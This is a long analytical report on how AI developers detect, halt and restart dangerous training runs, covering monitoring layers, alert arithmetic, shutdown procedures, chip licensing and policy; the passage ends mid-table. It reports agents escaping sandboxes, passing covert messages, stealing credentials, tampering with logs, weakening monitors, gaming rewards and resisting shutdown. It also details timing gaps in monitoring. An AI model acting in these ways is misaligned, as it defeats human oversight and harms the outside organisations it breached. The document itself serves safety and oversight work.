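Large drug trials have used stopping rules of this kind for decades. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug reviews the results at planned intervals. The company and the treating doctors normally don't see these results until the trial ends. Before its first review, the committee agrees on a boundary, the strength of evidence at which it would recommend stopping the trial.

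The boundary has to allow for repeated looks. Suppose a committee looks five times and stops whenever a difference between the groups has less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. Over the whole trial, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of producing such a difference at least once. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires much stronger evidence at earlier looks. With five looks, the chance of the difference arising by luck must be below about five in a million at the first look and about 4% at the last, which keeps a useless drug's overall chance of crossing the boundary at 5%.

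Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In 1989 the committee for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had two drugs withdrawn from the trial, although doctors were already prescribing them widely to heart patients. In the final count, 63 patients had died on the drugs and 26 on placebo, in groups of about 750 each.

An AI developer can copy the preset boundary, the outside committee and the lower bar for harm. It has no placebo group, so it has to use the forecast made before the run as the comparison. A committee that meets every few months is too slow to deal with an agent that has left its sandbox, but it suits the scheduled capability tests of a long pre-training run, where results take days. Trial committees may overrule their own boundary if other evidence contradicts it. For a training run, it would be safer to let the committee overrule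 the boundary only in favour of stopping, because a mistaken stop costs money but the developer can resume from a checkpoint.

### Six triggers

| Trigger | Who or what detects it first | Evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Capability above the permitted tier | Evaluators testing a checkpoint | A result above the forecast range, or tests that cannot rule out the higher tier |
| Agent acting outside its bounds | Automated monitor | One logged attempt that staff cannot explain within a time limit, even if a safeguard blocked it |
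| Failed safeguard | Engineers or red-teamers | One failed test, whether or not an agent has used the gap |
| Security breach | Security team | A credible sign that an intruder or agent reached the weights or secret credentials |
| Loss of monitoring | Separate watchdog program | Missing logs, or no signal from the monitor for a few minutes |
| Lapsed permit | Software that tracks the date and total FLOP | The date or the total |

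OpenAI paused Astra work that lacked the stricter safeguards, even though its evidence of capability was well short of proof. Triggers in general could sensibly follow this pattern, so that a run stops if the safeguards for the higher tier are not yet in place and continues if they are.

Defining when an agent has acted outside its bounds is harder. OpenAI had given the agents that built the first message board shared credentials for the package server so that they could install software, and the agents used these to leave one another notes. This required no hacking, so a criterion that mentioned only hacking would have missed it. The permit should list what each tool is for, and any other use should be a reason to investigate.

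A security breach can also disable the monitoring. During the July incident, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI later found agents weakening an internal monitoring system while they worked on coding tasks. The watchdog therefore needs credentials that no agent can reach. It should pause the run whenever the monitor's regular signal stops, even if no one knows why yet.

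### From an automated alert to a pause

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's layered monitoring in detail. The early layers use little computation and flag too many cases, and the later ones use more computation on fewer cases.

Simple classifiers called activation probes first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, in case they missed something. Frontier RL runs go straight to the second layer, where another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full transcripts and can run code to check it. For sensitive work, a last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and records of earlier incidents, then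 decides whether to page a person.

A high-priority page typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. They then have 30 minutes to clear it and must pause the work if they are still unsure, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff seem to have needed a reason to stop.

The reviewer model checks a frontier RL run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an agent that misbehaved just after one check could keep running for about 75 minutes: 30 until the next check, another 15 until the page goes out, and 30 while the teams decide. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, which shortens the delay considerably.

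Alerts are less likely to get a prompt response at night. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI pages people around the clock only for frontier training, because false alarms are too common to do so for everything. Other alerts reach people in working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. If evaluations count as "other", as the report implies, an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday. The agents in July escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody clears a critical alert within 30 minutes. This seems more urgent for evaluations than for training, which already has someone on call.

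Much of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out while working. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research outside OpenAI, including at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. When an episode triggers a misalignment monitor, OpenAI leaves the episode's reward unchanged and keeps the episode in the training data. It does this to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, which it has seen happen.

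That choice protects the monitor, but it can let a faulty grader keep rewarding the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that this had happened in a run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Agents in that run were sometimes rewarded when they probed for hidden files and evaluation code. Ignoring an alert may therefore do more harm than it appears to, because the model keeps learning from the episode that triggered it.

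### OpenAI's detection times

The detection times OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 come from one replay and one live run. In the replay of the July events, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. In the live September run, the alert came within 15 minutes, and human review began three minutes later. OpenAI believes such an alert in July would have let its responders interrupt the agents well before they could access external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

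These are the company's own figures. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. A replay is also an easier test than a live run, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to improve how reliably its monitor caught the types of behaviour that occurred in July, and recorded agents cannot change tactics when someone responds to them. In the real incident, these monitors were not running on the evaluations, and OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the breach until 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

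The September alert is better evidence, because the staff did not know an escape was coming. But one success doesn't show how many escapes the system misses. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It would learn more by planting simulated escapes in live runs without warning the people on call, and outsiders would learn more if it published the results. If the system caught 20 out of 20 planted escapes, OpenAI could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of escapes like those. OpenAI would still know little about kinds of escape nobody had thought to plant.

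### Why most alerts are false

An RL run consists of episodes, each of which is one try at a task. Suppose a run has a million episodes a day, and one episode in ten million contains a real escape attempt. A monitor catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless episodes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per day | 1,000,000 × 0.0001 | 100 |
| Real attempts per day | 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
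| Real alerts per day | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.09 ÷ 100.09 | About 1 in 1,100 |

A monitor that correctly clears 99.99% of harmless episodes therefore produces about 1,100 false alerts for each real one. The staff would see a real alert roughly every 11 days. Spending the full 30 minutes on each alert would take 50 hours of work a day, or about six people on eight-hour shifts. Pausing the whole run for each alert would be impossible, because the pauses would add up to 50 hours a day.

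More layers of review greatly reduce the number of false alerts that reach people. If an investigating agent cleared 99% of the false alerts and passed on 95% of the real ones, people would receive about one false alert a day, and about one alert in 13 would be real. The system would then catch 85.5% of real attempts instead of 90%. This assumes that the two layers make unrelated mistakes. If both are AI models with similar training, an attempt that gets past one may well get past the other.

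OpenAI's counts suggest that the assumed false-alarm rate is reasonable. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that over the five months to March 2026, an earlier monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The alert rate would be 0.005% for 20 million sessions, or 0.002% for 50 million. The system produced no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that nothing serious happened or that the system failed to detect serious incidents.

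The share of alerts that are real can also change quickly. If agents found a way out and real attempts rose to one in 100,000 episodes, the same monitor would produce nine real alerts a day alongside 100 false ones, so about one in 12 would be real before any further review. Staff who had spent months clearing false alarms might not notice the difference. After one confirmed escape, they should take the next alert much more seriously, especially if it involves the same tool.

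### How much to stop

Because false alarms are so common, a developer needs responses less drastic than a full halt. OpenAI is working towards tiered responses and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. The tiers could naturally escalate from stopping the episode to stopping the environment, the run or all runs.

Stopping one episode loses almost no work. If software stopped every episode that triggered an alert in the example, the run would lose work from only 100 falsely flagged episodes out of a million, so nobody needs to approve each stop first. OpenAI already does something similar with a model it uses on long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

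An environment is the set-up in which many episodes take place, including the tools, files and network settings. Training in an environment should stop when the fault lies in its set-up, for example if a firewall setting leaves a route to the internet. The run can continue on other tasks. The whole run has to stop if nobody can monitor it, if its permit lapses, or if the model has learned to misbehave across several environments.

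Stopping all runs makes sense when they share the component that failed. For example, agents in separate evaluations used the package server to pass on exploits and stolen credentials, so ending one episode would have left whatever it had shared available to the others. After discovering the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

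Stopping broadly first and narrowing the stop later works well when the extent of a problem is unknown. Starting with one episode and widening the stop as evidence comes in would suit a model that cheats on a spreadsheet task, but it would give escaped agents time to spread. For a suspected escape, the first stop should cover everything that shares a network, credentials or weights with the agent.

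### When a stop is worth its cost

The developer should stop a run when the probability of harm (*p*) times the size of the harm (*H*) exceeds the cost of stopping (*C*). The break-even probability is *C* ÷ *H*.

At two dollars per chip-hour, instead of the one dollar used so far, a lost day on a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million. If the feared harm is $10 billion, the break-even probability is 4.8 million ÷ 10 billion = 0.00048, or about 1 in 2,100. At one dollar, it is about 1 in 4,200. Strictly, *p* is the probability that stopping the run would prevent the harm, and stopping prevents very little once a thief has copied the weights, however bad the theft.

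A half-hour pause costs $100,000, so it breaks even if it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion harm. Under OpenAI's procedure, the run normally continues while responders investigate. If one in 13 of the alerts that reach them is a real escape attempt, pausing first would be worth the cost even if only about one in 8,000 real attempts led to a harm of that size that the pause would prevent. With about one such alert a day, the run would lose about 2% of its time. For alerts that have already passed several layers of review, pausing first looks like the better rule.

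The same rule can also justify stopping the run altogether. In the example, a real escape attempt occurs every ten days. If one attempt in 200 caused $10 billion in harm, the expected loss would be $5 million a day, slightly more than it costs to keep the cluster idle. A developer that believed those figures would need better containment before running the model at all.

### Where the calculation breaks down

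Nobody knows the probability that a run will cause serious harm. One careful reviewer might estimate 1 in 200 and another 1 in 20,000. Because the break-even point is 1 in 2,100, they would disagree about whether to stop. There is no record of similar runs to settle the disagreement, and a developer that wants to continue can easily choose the lower estimate. Preset triggers avoid much of this difficulty because staff only have to establish that logs are missing or that an agent reached the internet. The break-even calculation is more useful before the run, for deciding how sensitive the triggers should be.

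Estimating the harm at $10 billion implies that money could make up for it, but nobody can recall a copied model or a released pathogen, whereas the developer can resume a paused run if the alarm turns out to be false. This difference is a good reason to pause when the estimates conflict.

However, the rule becomes useless if the harm is large enough. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability for a one-day stop is about 1 in 2.1 million. Hardly anyone could honestly claim that a frontier run is safer than that, so the developer would have to stop every day and never train anything. For harms of this size, it makes more sense to set conditions that a run must meet to continue, such as working containment and monitoring, than to multiply a guessed probability by an enormous harm.

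The rule also needs an event to trigger it, and a model may get worse gradually. OpenAI found that agents probed their environment more as training progressed in a run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. Each case might have looked like another odd episode among millions.

Staff can catch slow drift by setting a limit on the rate. Suppose monitors flag 700 cases of probing in the first week, out of seven million episodes, and the number grows by 10% a week. The second week's 770 cases would not alarm anyone. But a rule to stop the run at 50% above the first week's rate would take effect in the sixth week, at about 1,130 cases. If the rule compared each week only with the one before, 10% growth would never trigger it. A committee like those in drug trials could do this well, because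 it can review accumulated results on a fixed schedule and does not have to react within minutes.

An unexplained fall in the rate should also prompt a review. The model may have stopped probing, or it may have learned to probe without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the weekly count would look the same in either case. Before treating the fall as an improvement, staff would have to check network logs and other records that do not depend on what the model writes.

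## Carrying out a stop: software controls, data-centre power and chip licences

Once someone has decided to stop a run, staff have to halt the computation without losing the saved work, the evidence or control of the weights. Ordinary software can do most of this, and staff can cut the power if the software fails. Researchers have also designed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licences.

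### The steps of an orderly stop

For an RL run with tools, the steps should go roughly in this order.

1. Withdraw the agents' tools and network access, because an agent can reach outside systems only through these.
2. Suspend the jobs, which halts the computation but leaves the state of the run in the chips' memory.
3. Save a checkpoint from that memory. With the jobs suspended, nothing changes while the software is copying.
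4. Lock the weights by removing everyone's permission to copy or run any checkpoint, including the new one.
5. Preserve the logs. Staff turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs and the agents' working files to storage that nobody on the run can alter.
6. Account for copies by checking the register of checkpoints against the disks, the evaluators' machines and the services employees use. This can take days, and new copies could appear in the meantime if the weights were still unlocked.

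OpenAI's July incident shows why withdrawing agents' access is not enough if they keep running. On 4 July, an internal package server that the agents were using as a message board broke down under their traffic. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents also regained internet access on 8 July by making the server send requests for them. An agent rebuilt the message board too, and two days later one shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials. This was not a failed stop, because OpenAI was repairing a server and had not decided to stop the evaluation. Still, agents that lose one route may look for another, so their jobs should stop within seconds of losing access.

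A stop that cuts off network access must also cut off access to shared services. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach internal services and network links that led outside. A firewall around the agents' machines would have left those routes open. The report also concludes that workloads must not be able to change their own network boundaries, because an agent could then undo the stop.

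Logs need protection long before anyone decides to stop a training run. Some agents tried to hide their cheating by altering their message logs or running malicious code in the grader's environment. OpenAI found that none of the log tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors read. If it had, copying the logs afterwards would only have preserved the altered version.

Refusing the model's output, as OpenAI's *Control Room* does, may not stop a program the agent has already started, because that program may no longer need the model. Staff still have to suspend the job and look for programs it left running on other machines.

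The order should change if the main danger is different. If an intruder is copying the weights, staff should first lock them and disconnect the storage. In ordinary pre-training, the model has no tool access to withdraw, so if a permit has lapsed or a test result is late, it would be reasonable to let the run reach its next scheduled checkpoint.

### Cutting the power

Cutting power is right when staff can no longer trust the software that would suspend the jobs, for example because an agent has taken control of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It is also right when harm is happening too fast for an orderly stop.

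A power cut erases the chips' working memory. The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, any logs not yet written to disk, and traces of what the agents were doing, which may be the best evidence of how they got out. A cut during a save can also ruin the new checkpoint, so the software should keep the previous one until it has verified the new one. Checkpoints already on disk survive, so staff have to guard the disks during the outage and lock the files as soon as the storage has power again.

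Opening a data centre's main breaker may not stop a training run, because many data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails. The sudden loss of a large load can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost at once, and grid operators had to act to control the voltage. The hypothetical 90-day run draws about a tenth of that. A well-designed switch would cut all power, including backup power, to the accelerators and the outside network links, but leave cooling, cameras and log storage running.

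Koopmanschap and Barten describe a non-emergency use for power cuts. Under the agreements they examine, inspectors would have hardware powered off when they could not verify what it was doing, and would keep checking that it stayed off. They would shut down the whole facility only as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because all the chips would be in monitored facilities, where an operator can cut the power from a single point.

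Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, agree that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as they are confined to data centres. They rate data-centre controls as technically ready but give their lowest rating to software for monitoring and restricting chip use, which they warn may be easier to subvert. They are assessing what governments could impose on developers, who might not cooperate. A developer that wants to stop its own run can rely on its software much more.

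### What idle hardware costs

At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving the hypothetical run's cluster idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks. With hourly checkpoints, even a sudden power cut destroys at most one hour of work, worth $200,000. An orderly stop loses almost none, because the software saves the training state first.

The assumed price was low by October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October rates for Nvidia's H100, which is about as fast as the chip in the example.

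| Price per chip-hour | One hour of lost work | One idle day | Two idle weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | $200,000 | $4.8 million | $67 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $274,000 | $6.6 million | $92 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised rate) | $353,000 | $8.5 million | $119 million |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that chip rents have also risen since January, by 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200. If completed H100 rentals rose by the same 35%, $2 would have been about right in January.

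A developer that owns its chips pays no rent but loses the use of them while they age. It can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, such as serving customers or running the investigation, provided the fault isn't in the cluster. Turning the chips off saves comparatively little. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for the 150-megawatt site costs about $216,000 a day, less than 5% of the $4.8 million.

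Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a stop but creates more copies to protect. Hourly saves over 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints. A complete checkpoint includes the weights and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. For a trillion-weight model, each checkpoint could take up about 14 terabytes, so keeping them all would require about 30 petabytes. Developers therefore have a practical reason to delete old checkpoints, which also leaves fewer copies to account for after a stop.

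The commercial cost of delay is separate from the cost of idle hardware and may be much larger. If the new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about $380 million of revenue, nearly six times the cost of the idle chips at $2 an hour. Some of that revenue would arrive later, but some might go to a competitor for good. This loss is harder to calculate than a hardware bill because it depends on what competitors do. A manager who objects to a stop because of wasted chips may really be worried about losing a lead, which cheaper checkpoints wouldn't address.

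### Offline licensing

The controls described so far belong to the developer or its data centre. A control built into the chip could still work after someone moved or stole the hardware. Some proposals go as far as inference-only chips, which can run a model but cannot train one efficiently. Offline licensing is more flexible because it lets a chip do any kind of work until it uses up an allowance.

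Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that uses firmware, the basic software built into a device. A regulator digitally signs each licence with a private key that only it has, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator returns a small signed file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance.
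3. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the licence is meant for it. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before, which prevents reuse.
4. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence file by any route. The regulator halts the chip by no longer issuing licences. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that only this approach can give an outsider a reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking licences would only make the chip stop sooner.

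Petrie's 2024 design measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. His sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Cycles are simple to count, but the amount of training done per cycle varies. If the developer raised the chips' utilisation from 40% to 50%, it would get a quarter more FLOP from the same licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) instead describes licences for a set number of operations, after which the chip would shut down or continue at reduced capacity.

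Suppose each chip in the hypothetical run had an allowance of 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation a chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the allowance would last 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. All 100,000 chips would run out at about the same time, when the run had reached 10^26 FLOP. But the developer could do the full 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP by spreading the work over 310,000 chips with the same allowance. A per-chip allowance therefore caps the run's total compute only if the regulator also knows how many chips are taking part.

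A licence is also a slow way to stop a run. If the regulator became worried on the first day of a 29-day licence, the chips could keep running for another four weeks. Shorter licences would fix this, but today's chips may not have enough secure memory to record them. Used licences must be recorded in memory that an attacker can't rewrite, and Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days, and the hypothetical run would do a fifth of its work in that time. He suggests avoiding the record by having each chip generate a random request for the regulator to sign, since an old signature would not match a new request.

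Owners might also save up unused licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue new licences until it receives proof from the chip that the old ones have been used. Power cuts complicate the accounting, because in the 2024 design a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off. This inconveniences honest owners, but it also makes the effect of a power cut last longer, because the chip needs another licence before it can resume.

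Someone with physical access might also bypass the firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and disables it when the block's own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

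Each block would need its own licences. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day per block, the hypothetical cluster would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Nobody could approve these by hand, so a machine would have to sign them. The regulator would need to protect that machine at least as carefully as the chips.

### Signatures for one particular run

An offline licence controls whether a chip can work, but not what it works on. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could apply to a single run. In this design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which handles everything passing between the chip and the outside. The guarantee processor can enforce rules on the chip's work and produce signed records of it.

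The developer would describe the run in a form that the processors could check, and the authority would authorise it by signing that description. Each processor would allow only work that matched it. When the chips exchanged results, the processors would attach a receipt to each result for the computation behind it and add up the receipts, so that moving to more chips would not reset the count. They would block any operation that would take the run over its limit. According to Petrie and colleagues, an outsider could use the receipts to confirm that the total was below the limit without learning the exact figure.

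The same system could enforce hold points. The permit for the 90-day run required a test at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on about day 12. The processors could stop at that amount until they had verified a test result. This would keep a manager from quietly skipping the test, but it could not make a poor test informative. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to underperform in evaluations, and that preventing this is an open problem. They also point out that a chip can't detect how people will use its results, so it could not distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to repair from someone looking for one to exploit.

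If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets, including the key used to sign the records. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. The designers would need to be confident that an ordinary fault or a maintenance error could not set this off across 100,000 chips.

### What exists and what is still a design

| Control | How soon it takes effect | State in 2026 |
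|---|---|---|
| Refusing model output | Within 35 seconds at OpenAI | In use |
| Suspending jobs | Seconds to minutes | Standard software |
| Cutting power | At once, if backup supplies are off too | Standard equipment |
| Offline licensing by firmware | When the allowance runs out | Design; some chips have useful security features |
| Security blocks inside the chip | When the allowance runs out | Design |
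| Flexible guarantees for a run | Before the next forbidden operation | Design; some components exist |

The H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine and can reject older versions, which Petrie considered enough for a basic form of offline licensing. In 2024 he thought a firmware version could be in use within a year and a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. That was optimistic, as Koopmanschap and Barten still listed firmware licensing as a proposal in July 2026. In August 2025 Nvidia said publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

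Flexible guarantees are further off. Their designers wrote in April 2025 that strong physical security and the required checking methods could take several years to develop. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof enclosure. "Confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip works on it, provides some of the other parts. In April 2025 it did not yet work on jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. Barnett and colleagues (2025) gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest rating, which is for technology without even working prototypes. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a global "Compute Pause Button" built partly from such mechanisms, but acknowledge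 that some of them are not ready to deploy.

For now, a developer has to rely on software and the power supply to stop a run. If chip licences become available, they will probably be most useful as a slower backup for when an owner refuses to stop.

### Stolen keys and the power to switch off

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key could leave the chips permanently unusable. Backup copies protect against destruction but make theft easier. Petrie's 2025 design therefore requires several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, and uses different keys for different batches of chips.

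For example, five organisations might each hold a key, and a licence might need signatures from any three of them. If each organisation had an independent 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, the thief would have about a 1 in 860 chance of getting at least three keys. If all five used the same faulty security software, the protection would be much weaker.

Sharing the keys also changes who can stop a run. If any three of five signatures are enough, one organisation cannot stop a run alone, because the others can sign without it. Requiring all five would let any organisation stop a run, as stop-work authority lets any worker stop a job, but a single lost key would halt every chip. A reasonable compromise is to let one organisation withhold licences for a few days while the others review its reasons.

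Manufacturers also hold keys, which they use to approve firmware. A dishonest employee could use one to sign a version without the licence check, or someone could sign one by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Chip owners who dislike licensing would look for errors like this and could refuse updates that fixed them.

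If the licence server failed or lost its connection, the whole cluster could end up idle when nobody meant to stop it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or by hand. Licences that last this long cannot also give a regulator a way to halt a run within minutes. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so at least one means of stopping a run should be out of the model's reach.

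Whoever controls the chip licences could use them for purposes unrelated to safety, such as disabling a competitor's chips or putting pressure on another country. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, and letting chips without a current licence continue to do a limited set of harmless work. Another option is to have the chips only report what they do. This would be easier for governments to accept, but it could not stop a training run.

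### California's full-shutdown bill and copies held by others

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* initially covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The hypothetical run would be covered, since it uses three times as many operations and costs about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour.

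A full shutdown meant ending the training of the model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. Stopping the cluster would therefore not have been enough if employees were already using a checkpoint. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill would also have required companies that run large clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. If the developer rented its chips, the cluster operator could then have stopped a run that the developer would not or could not stop.

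Critics of early versions of the bill objected that a developer that had published a model's weights could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker might have to switch it off. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. Shutdown requirements have since reappeared in federal bills.

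The amendment made the duty achievable, but it would have let a developer comply while stolen or published copies kept running elsewhere. Finding those copies could be impossible. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a runaway system through its internet addresses, but they doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, either of which could do enormous damage to people who had nothing to do with the model.

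A stolen copy has to run on somebody's chips, so chip licences could in principle stop it. But the millions of AI chips already in use need no licence, and about 25 H100s would have enough memory to hold the two terabytes of weights from the hypothetical run. Flexible guarantees could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, but this would help only if the protection was in place before the theft.

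## Restarting after a stop, with the pauses of 2026 as cases

Halting a run removes the immediate danger, but unless somebody changes the model, the tasks or the network, the run will restart with the same fault. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations overloaded the server they were using as a message board. The security team rebuilt the server before it understood what the agents had been doing, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

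The team had repaired the damage it could see. A restart needs its own approval because everyone involved would rather get back to work, and someone has to ask what else was wrong before the run resumes.

### Four conditions for a restart

The first condition is that investigators can explain the failure. OpenAI's later investigation found causes that repairing the server could not have fixed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A stuck agent that training has rewarded for seeking workarounds will probably try the shared server again.

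A full explanation can take months. A developer could reasonably restart with a partial explanation if the containment would hold regardless of what the agent was trying to do, but whoever approves the restart should then state that the approval relies on containment alone.

Staff also have to test the fix, preferably by recreating the failure. OpenAI did this in the first half of 2026 with the long-horizon model, built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, the model had got around its sandbox to post results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on Slack. OpenAI withdrew access, added safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. They missed a command that would have killed every program the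 model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. An outside reviewer might have rated that attempt as more severe, since luck prevented the damage.

The test has to cover the weights as well as the safeguards, because a model may already have learned the behaviour that caused the stop. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in RL was gaming its rewards. The company returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training environments, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Going back would have achieved little on its own, because the model would have learned the same behaviour again in the same environments. For the hypothetical 90-day run, losing three days would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

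Someone then has to check other runs for the same fault, because examining only the run that raised the alarm would miss incidents in the others. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's continuing review of its models' activity has led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

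The last condition is that the person who approves the restart must not have a deadline that depends on it. Test results are often ambiguous, and a manager who is three weeks late will tend to read them generously. Deadline pressure may affect smaller decisions too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. One person's doubt should be enough to stop a run, but restarting it should require at least two signatures, including one from outside the team.

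### Pausing for a set time or until the evidence is in

A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has found by then. It is easy to announce, and nobody can shorten it by arguing that the fix is good enough. But a halted run produces no escapes even if its sandbox has serious flaws, so time passing without an escape is no evidence that a restart would be safe.

A pause that ends on evidence lasts until staff show that the stated conditions hold. It suits the problem better than a pause of fixed length, but the people who want to restart usually produce the evidence, and they may lower the standard as costs mount. A sensible approach therefore combines the two, with written conditions and a minimum length that allows a proper investigation.

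A short quiet period after the restart is weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose that before the stop, an agent tried to escape about once every ten days, at random intervals. If the fix did nothing, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no attempt in the next two weeks. That chance would fall to 5% only after 30 days, and Run B, the hypothetical RL run on hacking tasks, lasts 20 days.

Restarting at a smaller scale is safer but produces evidence even more slowly. At a tenth of the scale, the same unrepaired fault would lead to one attempt every 100 days on average, so there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in two weeks. Staff therefore have to provoke the failure, for example by giving agents impossible tasks and leaving a harmless decoy within reach.

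### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restart | Who decided |
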